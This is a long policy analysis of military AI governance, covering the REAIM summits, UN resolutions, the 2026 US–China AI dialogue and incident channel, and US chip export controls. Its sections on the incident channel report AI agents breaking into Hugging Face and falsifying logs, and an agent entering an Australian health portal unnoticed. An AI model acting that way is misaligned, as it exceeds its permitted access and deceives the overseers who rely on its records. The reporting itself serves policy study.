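The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points, and in most of them governments only recognise or welcome something. Their firmest promise is to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. This doesn't require humans to control those decisions, since a commander could answer for a strike on a target that software had chosen. The governments also acknowledged that adopting AI too slowly could put a country at a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early could cause accidental harm. Human rights experts complained that the statement did not deal with weapons such as AI-guided drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military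 artificial intelligence*.

The Seoul document was more specific. Its endorsers promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, 2024). They also wanted to stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. Just Security judged that the document gave little detail on how governments would carry out its actions.

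Spain tried to correct that with its foreign ministry's *REAIM Pathways to Action*, which reads more like advice to a defence ministry than a declaration of principles. It recommends that governments train operators before they use a system, test each system for its intended uses, and review new weapons for compliance with international law. It also recommends that they keep records that let investigators work out what went wrong, and consider appointing a senior official for responsible AI. The document names "loss of control" as a risk of military AI.

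The international measures are voluntary and mostly about sharing information. States might exchange policies, hold joint tabletop exercises, or visit each other's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". They might also consider crisis-communication arrangements to avoid unintended escalation. These arrangements are the closest the summits have come to the AI hotline that Ruhl proposes, but the text doesn't say who would communicate or which events would prompt a message.

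### Who endorsed them

The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes both China and the United States among the endorsers at the 2023 summit in The Hague, but press reports disagree about China's position. Lee's 2024 Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, also counts China among the endorsers at The Hague. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says that both earlier summits had the support of about 60 nations, "excluding China". The 2026 report probably confused the two summits. The official list has 57 names, one of them Palestine, although several newspapers gave the total as 60 or more.

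China sent a delegation to the 2024 Seoul summit and took part in the ministers' discussion but chose not to support the text, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), which cites the South Korean foreign ministry's count of 61 endorsers. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* says that 96 countries attended. Russia did not attend because the hosts had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

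At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the document when the summit closed on 5 February. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, puts the number at 40 by 26 February. An undated list from the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. Even 45 is well below the totals for the earlier summits.

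Twenty-four of the 57 endorsers on the 2023 list are missing from the latest Spanish one, including China, the United States, Poland, all three Baltic states, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar. The Spanish list adds twelve states, among them Ukraine, Pakistan, Kenya and the Philippines. Three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) endorsed the document at A Coruña, compared with four at The Hague.

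### Why support fell

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the recent fear that the United States would annex Greenland. The absence of Poland and the Baltic states fits this explanation, since they depend heavily on American protection and might not have wanted to endorse a document that the United States had not. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine endorsed it even though they also have reason to worry about Russia. Tension between the United States and Europe also doesn't explain why the four Arab states dropped out.

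The text itself may have put some governments off. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal obligation. Governments can more easily agree that testing matters than accept a list of tests that a parliament or a journalist could later ask about. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as being in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wants responsible limits but fears that its adversaries will not observe them.

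The organisers had also planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks they lost momentum because of the delay. It rejects another explanation, that states had shifted their attention to the UN, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves. Their sponsorship shows only that those two countries wanted both forums. A government with a small diplomatic staff could still have decided that the UN was enough.

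### Why Washington stayed out

The Trump administration explained its attitude most clearly in October 2025, three months before the summit, when the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI. The summit's organisers had sponsored the resolution, and the United States had supported its predecessor. According to Just Security, American diplomats said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and over American forces. A week after A Coruña, the United States also opposed a UN scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. An American diplomat told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

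Neither objection applies well to REAIM, which is outside the UN and produces only non-binding documents. In the statement on the scientific panel, the United States said that it would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI. It already had such an arrangement in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of ten voluntary measures that the Biden administration launched at The Hague in 2023. By November of that year, 45 countries had joined, many of them American allies, and China had not, according to the South China Morning Post. The group held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but its work stopped after the change of administration in 2025.

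The end of the Political Declaration's work suggests that the administration's reluctance went beyond the UN. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is a more convincing explanation. Just Security notes that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and accepts "any lawful use" of AI as the limit. The Pentagon had just told its forces to move faster, so it had little reason to endorse a document about audits and training requirements, whoever sponsored it.

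### Why Beijing stayed out

Li Chijiang, an arms control official in the foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation at A Coruña. According to the ministry's account, relayed by Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he said that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. He wanted the UN to play its part and called for rules "based on broad consensus". The account gives no reason for China's decision not to endorse the document. Disagreement over human control was probably not the reason, since the document also stresses human judgement and responsibility.

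At the Hague summit, China's delegates had already recommended working through the UN, but they still endorsed the document. China's main objection in Seoul, according to Just Security, was to new wording on nuclear weapons. The Spanish document contains no such wording, but its endorsers say they are putting into practice the principles of earlier documents, including the Seoul text. China may have declined to endorse it because that would have meant accepting by reference what it had refused in 2024.

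Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, gave other reasons, which Geopolitechs also relays. He argued that "responsible use" was too vague, that the rules could preserve the advantage of Western countries, and that China needed freedom to develop its own military AI while it was catching up. He also thought that neither power could verify what the other was doing. These are one journalist's views, not official policy, but the last two closely resemble Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma. Jin's accusation that the United States preferred exclusive rules written with its allies was less convincing, because Washington had by then abandoned its own attempt at such rules.

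Li spoke for the foreign ministry and not the PLA, which also limited what he could have promised. Even a Chinese endorsement at A Coruña would not by itself have changed anything in the armed forces.

### What states took from the Global Commission

At the first summit the Dutch government announced a Global Commission on military AI, made up of experts who would study the subject and advise states. It published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. RSIS compared the commission's five core recommendations with the document that states endorsed five months later, and found only two of them in it:

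- Governments should base their development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- They should adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout the life of an AI system.

States left out the other three:

- a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- a permanent forum for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge.

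Governments can carry out both surviving recommendations at home, but each omitted one would have required states to create something together. RSIS attributes the loss of the nuclear recommendation to nuclear-armed states that do not want conditions on their arsenals. This can't be the whole reason, because four of them, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, had endorsed the nuclear wording in Seoul. The commission's demand for a legally binding promise was probably harder to accept. For the other two omissions, RSIS cites the cost of running new institutions. States did agree to consider regional centres and lists of contacts, which would be cheaper versions of the expert network.

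### The UN resolutions

After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Resolution 79/239, adopted in 2024, put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others. In his report the following year, he recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" to deal with military AI as a whole.

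States gave him much less. Resolution 80/58 provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, at which they could discuss his report, proposals for rules and next steps but had no mandate to negotiate. The General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, which fits its stated preference for the UN, although three days of informal talks would not have required it to give anything up.

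The Netherlands and South Korea put forward their joint resolution on military AI again in autumn 2026. South Korea's official website reported that the UN had adopted it for a third year running (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026).

Separate UN talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons. They take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, and its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations in November 2026 on rules for machines that could kill without human control. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Campaigners blamed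 Russia and the United States. That autumn, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution on the same weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Just Security had expected a weak result in these talks to increase pressure to negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. It also doubted that states would agree to a second formal process there on the rest of military AI. Without a second process, the wider subject would have to wait or become part of the talks on autonomous weapons.

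In the UN body that works by consensus, the United States and Russia take part but can limit the text to what they already accept. Other states can outvote them in the General Assembly, but the result does not bind the countries that voted no.

### Can middle powers set the rules first?

The obvious criticism of REAIM is that it can't reduce a rivalry when the two main rivals have stayed away. Just Security notes that no major military power is now strongly engaged in REAIM, and thinks this makes it harder for any rule to spread worldwide. RSIS argues that the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, can keep them going. That is a good reason to think the summits could survive without the two rivals, but it doesn't show that the summits would influence them.

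Middle powers might have some influence as customers. American companies want to sell military technology to countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. If enough buyers required audit records and proof of testing, a supplier might find it cheaper to include them with every version of its product, including the one it sold to the Pentagon. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies, with help from people at Microsoft and Hitachi America. Influence through purchasing seems plausible, but it depends on buyers refusing equipment that doesn't meet their requirements, and it would have little effect on the PLA, which has its own suppliers.

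The record on nuclear weapons only weakly supports the argument for middle powers. The Seoul summit may have added to the pressure on Beijing before the Lima statement. But the summit took its wording on nuclear weapons from the American, British and French paper of 2022, so the norm came from nuclear powers.

The criticism of the summits is mostly right for measures that work between two particular rivals. Spain and the Netherlands could agree on how to notify each other when a drone malfunctions, but neither is likely to mistake the other's drone for an attack. The American and Chinese navies might make that mistake, and the document's advice on crisis communication would help them only if both governments adopted it.

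The case for the middle powers is better on how each country runs its own forces. An army that tests its systems properly and trains its operators will probably have fewer accidents whether or not its rival does the same. The proposal for "AI safety in parallel" rests on the same reasoning. The summits can spread these habits among the countries that attend. RSIS thinks any future summit should concentrate on this instead of producing a fourth document, but the A Coruña meeting ended with no indication that there would be another summit.

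## The US–China talks on AI risk, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China declined to endorse the A Coruña document in February 2026, and by then their own talks on AI had lapsed. Officials had met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. The talks revived in September 2026, when the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary leads for Washington and the vice premier responsible for trade leads for Beijing, so the process has grown out of tariff negotiations rather than military contacts.

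### Geneva, 2024

The talks originated at the Woodside summit of November 2023, where Biden and Xi also restored military contacts. According to the Los Angeles Times, the summit authorised the diplomacy that led to the Geneva talks, and Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Chhabra was a security official, but no military officer led either delegation.

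Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper does not say which delegation the four belonged to. It names only one participant, an American, and Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently.

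Jake Sullivan thinks the Chinese officials were sincere. American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. But Sullivan says China cared more about spreading AI through its economy, so misalignment and loss of control seemed "a bit abstract" to its officials. He also says they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

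Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He says that Chinese researchers follow American work closely and that the heads of China's leading laboratories have complained openly about a lack of computing power. He attributes China's lag in AI to that constraint.

If Sullivan is right, evidence of a real accident might change minds in Beijing. Such evidence would have less effect if Remler is right that Chinese officials already understood the danger and were using the meeting to press for chips. Both explanations could be partly true, since an official can find runaway AI far-fetched and also have instructions to complain about export controls.

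The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed six months later. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested.

### Mythos and the revival

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model. People in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health services, and the company restricted it. Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments had quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior official said the White House had not yet decided what form the channel should take.

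Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Most of them thought the first country to reach AGI would win everything, so slowing down to negotiate made no sense to them.

The two governments may have feared different things about Mythos, though the newspaper describes their alarm as shared. A Chinese official could worry simply because Americans had Mythos and might use it against Chinese networks. That would be a good reason to want a channel, even for an official who didn't believe an AI system could escape its developers' control. The alarm therefore doesn't show that Beijing had accepted the concern it brushed aside in Geneva.

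China could also ask why it should accept limits on a danger that the United States was creating, if only American companies were racing towards AGI. Some Americans expected Beijing to stress how far behind it was and ask for concessions on that ground, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and in talks with the Obama administration on cyber espionage.

The May summit led to a Board of Trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but the leaders did not agree on the AI channel until September. In between, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Chinese companies publish many of their models there, so the break-in mattered to China too.

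Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he left out chip export controls, the subject that had taken over the Geneva meeting. Beijing had not answered by the next day.

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry seems to have meant the first dialogue under the trade consultations, because officials had already met in Geneva. The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, as Xi's visit to Washington ended.

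### The two accounts of the September agreement

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the White House fact sheet. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's version, which was part of an eight-point consensus covering tariffs and other matters. The two are close:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
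| Name of the talks | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | a dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for AI-related incidents |

The visible difference between the two sides is what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept using "artificial intelligence".

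The difference in wording could matter once somebody has to use the channel. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but many people take the phrase to mean systems more capable than any human. A Chinese official who read it that way could argue that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a website was not an "SI incident". The Chinese wording is too broad, because almost any computer failure may soon be related to AI in some way.

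The governments also see the talks differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked the dialogue to a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. The United States had rejected such a role earlier that year. The two governments can still warn each other of accidents despite this disagreement, and doing so is probably easier if they leave the UN out of the talks.

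The channel and the dialogue are separate commitments, so in principle the channel could stay open if the dialogue stopped. But the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no date for opening it. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Little had changed by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

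### What happened in November

Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in charge of the technology. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned planning for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Planning for uncontrollable agents addresses loss of control in the frontier-AI sense, so the American side had at least listed the subject that failed in Geneva.

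Outside experts expected much less. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He argued that both are reluctant to make concessions because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The same reasoning applies to later rounds.

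Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He didn't say what the guardrails would cover or who would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead. The week of the meeting, he told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

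These remarks are compatible if Trump meant a private understanding between the two leaders, without outside rules. But nobody could check this, because the White House had not published an account of the meeting when the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported on it in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Bessent's claim that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions also rests on remarks made after the meeting.

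The next round of the dialogue was to be separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month, in text above an article by Gilad Abiri. He argued that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

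It is unclear whether the officials met on the 27th, so the process can't be judged by the results of that meeting. The September agreement remains the most recent one that both governments have described in similar terms. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A treasury secretary and a vice premier

Bessent's Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng. United Daily News reports that the two men co-chaired the September dialogue and that their teams prepared the next round within the trade consultations. China's foreign ministry seems to have little control over the schedule. According to Wallstreetcn, a journalist asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the department in charge but did not name it.

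The military talks run separately, which weakens the claim that security channels are the way to begin cooperation. The governments put AI on the agenda without needing their armed forces, through two officials who had the leaders' confidence and were already meeting regularly. The Geneva talks were more closely connected to the security establishment, through the National Security Council staff, but achieved less.

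Two attempts are too few to show that trade officials are better at negotiating on AI risk. Between the Geneva and Manhattan talks, American companies had developed Mythos and had a series of accidents, relations between the leaders had improved, and the Americans had excluded chips from the negotiations. A general might have reached the same agreement in September 2026, if the PLA had been willing to send one, and Bessent might have done no better in 2024 than Chhabra and Center did.

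As advocates of military channels can fairly point out, the trade route also leaves the AI dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The same officials negotiate tariffs, and the trade truce they agreed runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could stop too. One side could also offer cooperation on safety in exchange for trade concessions, the kind of bargaining MacCarthy and Schonander warn against. Military talks are similarly vulnerable to disputes over Taiwan, so neither route protects AI from the rest of the relationship.

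A treasury secretary may also be as suspicious of China as a general. Bessent, who is responsible for reducing shared risks with China, said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Security officials may still have a large role. The Treasury does not test models for hacking or weapons skills, and most of the people who do are at CAISI, the NSA and the nuclear weapons agency. If the dialogue moves on to comparing tests, Bessent will need some of those people to take part. Their role would then resemble that of the US Air Force, which helped to monitor the test ban after political leaders had agreed to it.

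### An agent in a health portal

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of the channel. One of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health portal on 18 June. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

The US–China channel would not have covered this case, since it has nothing to do with Australia. But suppose that the portal had belonged to a Chinese province. A warning would have had to pass through several steps before it reached Beijing and did any good:

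| Step | Who would act | In place in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI or the portal's owner | only as far as their own monitoring goes |
| Report by the company | OpenAI, to the US government | no national duty of the kind the channel needs |
| Decision that it is serious enough | US officials | no agreed threshold |
| Notice to the other state | the channel's staff | agreed in principle; no announced staff or opening date |
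| Response | Chinese officials | no announced procedure |

Detection is difficult. The owner of a website may notice an intruder without knowing that it is an AI agent or who developed it. The developer is better placed to know, but agents may falsify logs, as they did at Hugging Face. That attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

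The second step depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China may be closer to this, since its AI regulations already required some reporting in 2025. Without such a requirement, the US government relies on companies to report voluntarily, and they may delay because they want to establish the facts first or are worried about lawsuits or their reputation.

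A reporting deadline of a few days would have removed nearly all of the 84-day delay in the Australian case if OpenAI's staff knew in June. But if they found out in September, the problem was monitoring, and a reporting deadline would not have made them notice sooner.

Next, officials would have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to mention. The experts who spoke to VOA expect different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The portal intrusion would meet that threshold on the first day. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, an agent that looked around a portal and damaged nothing might never lead to a warning.

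If the threshold for sending a warning is low, agents may trigger warnings often by entering the wrong systems, and staff who receive one every day will stop treating them as urgent, but a high threshold would leave early signs of trouble unreported. Deciding what to report was easier for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, because a treaty can list missile launches in advance and everyone knows what a launch is. A sensible compromise might be to report minor intrusions together at regular meetings, as the American and Soviet navies did with near collisions, and use the channel only for intrusions that are ongoing or have done damage.

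Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that touches nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Her distinction is useful for deciding what to do, but the affected government may be unable to tell which kind of incident it faces. An American AI agent inside a Chinese health database would look like an American spying operation. A denial from Washington would not settle the question, because a government that had ordered the operation would also deny it.

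That makes speed important. If a warning arrives before the Chinese have found the intruder, it is some evidence of good faith, because spies don't usually disclose their own intrusions. After 84 days, perhaps once Chinese investigators have traced the agent to an American company, the same warning sounds like an excuse. The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 required each side to report certain nuclear accidents immediately. Public accounts of the AI channel mention no deadline, although Bessent has said that warnings should be prompt.

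A treasury secretary can negotiate a channel, but his department is not an obvious place for the staff who would have to send the message and judge, at any hour, whether an agent is still active. Triolo suggests giving the job to technical staff in a civilian body. That body would also need a quick way to reach military commanders, in case the other side had already mistaken the intrusion for an attack.

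The Chinese officials who received the warning would want to know how the agent got in, whether it had copied patient records, and how to keep it out. OpenAI might be the only organisation able to answer, and a full answer could expose weaknesses in the company's monitoring or a flaw that American systems share. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. American officials would therefore have to decide beforehand how much they could say. A warning that left out how the agent got in would be safer to send but might not help the province fix the flaw.

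## Export controls and their effect on the talks

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the chips developers need for the most capable AI models. It has been holding back China's AI industry while asking Beijing to cooperate on AI risk. Some people think the controls ruin any chance of serious talks, while others think they are one reason Beijing is willing to talk.

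### The rules since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most US export control rules, and the Defense, State and Energy departments help it decide on licences. Its rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and officials were expected to refuse most applications. The limits on chips applied only to those that were both very powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading American designer, soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections.

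The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size. This made it harder to evade the rule by combining many small chips. The Bureau also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from sending chips on to China.

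In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

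In December 2025, the Trump administration then approved sales to China of a better chip, Nvidia's H200, which is one tier below the company's best. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. Conditions in the Federal Register limit China to half as many of a given product as American customers receive. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026.

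### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as a leading customer of Oracle and Google's cloud services, and said that ByteDance and other Chinese companies drove much of the growth in Malaysian data centres.

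The rule of 16 November 2026 deals with this kind of renting. It works like this:

1. A supplier that wants to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre finds out who the centre's customers are and who owns them.
2. The supplier needs a licence if the centre will give a company based in China, or with a Chinese parent, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from some 20 other restricted places.
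3. If the centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence.
4. The Bureau decides each application case by case.

The Bureau calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its score is roughly 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 750 of these chips, as *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports. Leading laboratories train models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit also covers projects much smaller than theirs.

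The rule can also apply to chips already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one. Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and files monthly reports. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

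How much the controls will hurt China depends on enforcement. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes case-by-case review to mean that the Bureau is open to granting licences. It adds that the Bureau has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies but gets no licence within 90 days.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed its release. After a scandal at Nvidia, the Commerce Department was being criticized at the time for letting too many chips reach China.

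### How controls can obstruct talks

Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as a trap, according to Jake Sullivan, and the chip controls give them some reason to. If both countries paused AI development where they were, the United States would keep its lead. If they agreed on a common ceiling, Chinese companies could in principle catch up to it, but the controls would make that harder.

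American officials have sometimes encouraged this suspicion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes a package "designed to further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips. Bessent warned in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. He proposed the AI incident alert system to Beijing the same month. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has since denied that Washington is pursuing "the strangulation of China", as The Korea Times reports.

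China's foreign ministry, for its part, dismissed calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development for safety's sake as "fear-mongering".

Even arguments for talks can sound threatening to the other side. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials have argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptical senators, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to refuse talks.

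The controls also give Beijing a grievance to raise before anything else, as its delegates did in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 the two sides could leave chips out of the talks because they were only arranging to exchange views and warnings. An agreement on the size of training runs would probably involve counting chips, and China might object to letting foreigners count its chips while Washington decides how many China can have.

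Another problem is that the same American officials often work on both the export controls and the talks. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the delegation in Geneva, had also worked on the chip controls at the National Security Council. The overlap grew in 2026. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent promoted the AI dialogue and called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Bureau released the rule that his department had helped write.

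If Bessent's team asked how much computing power a Chinese laboratory used, the Chinese side would have to consider whether the answer would affect the next export control. But an official with influence over both AI risk policy and export controls can make promises about both, unlike a safety expert with no say over export licences.

### The sanctions on Li Shangfu

Sanctions can also make a particular counterpart hard to meet. In 2018 the United States sanctioned General Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department, because the department had bought fighter aircraft and air defence missiles from Russia. The sanctions were unrelated to AI chips, and Li was still under them when he became China's defence minister in March 2023.

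Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to meet Li Shangfu, China's defence minister, at a conference in Singapore in June 2023. China declined, and the two men only shook hands at a dinner. American officials said that the US sanctions on Li did not prevent a meeting. For Beijing, though, a formal meeting would have meant sending a minister to meet a government that was still sanctioning him.

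The sanctions explain only part of the breakdown, since China had already refused Austin's call after the balloon incident, when Li was not yet minister. Austin later spoke to Li's successor, Dong Jun, who was not under sanctions, but Biden and Xi had by then agreed to restore military contacts, so the change of minister may have mattered little.

A similar difficulty could arise with AI. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among companies it says have Chinese military backing. The list does not forbid talking to them, but it might make it awkward for an official to ask their engineers for help during an incident.

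### CoCom and the Cold War treaties

During the Cold War, the United States embargoed technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms limits with it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including computers, and all of them had to agree to any exception.

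The United States and the Soviet Union signed every arms control treaty from the limited test ban to START I while CoCom, the Western system of export controls on the Soviet bloc, was operating. The United States also told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons during those years.

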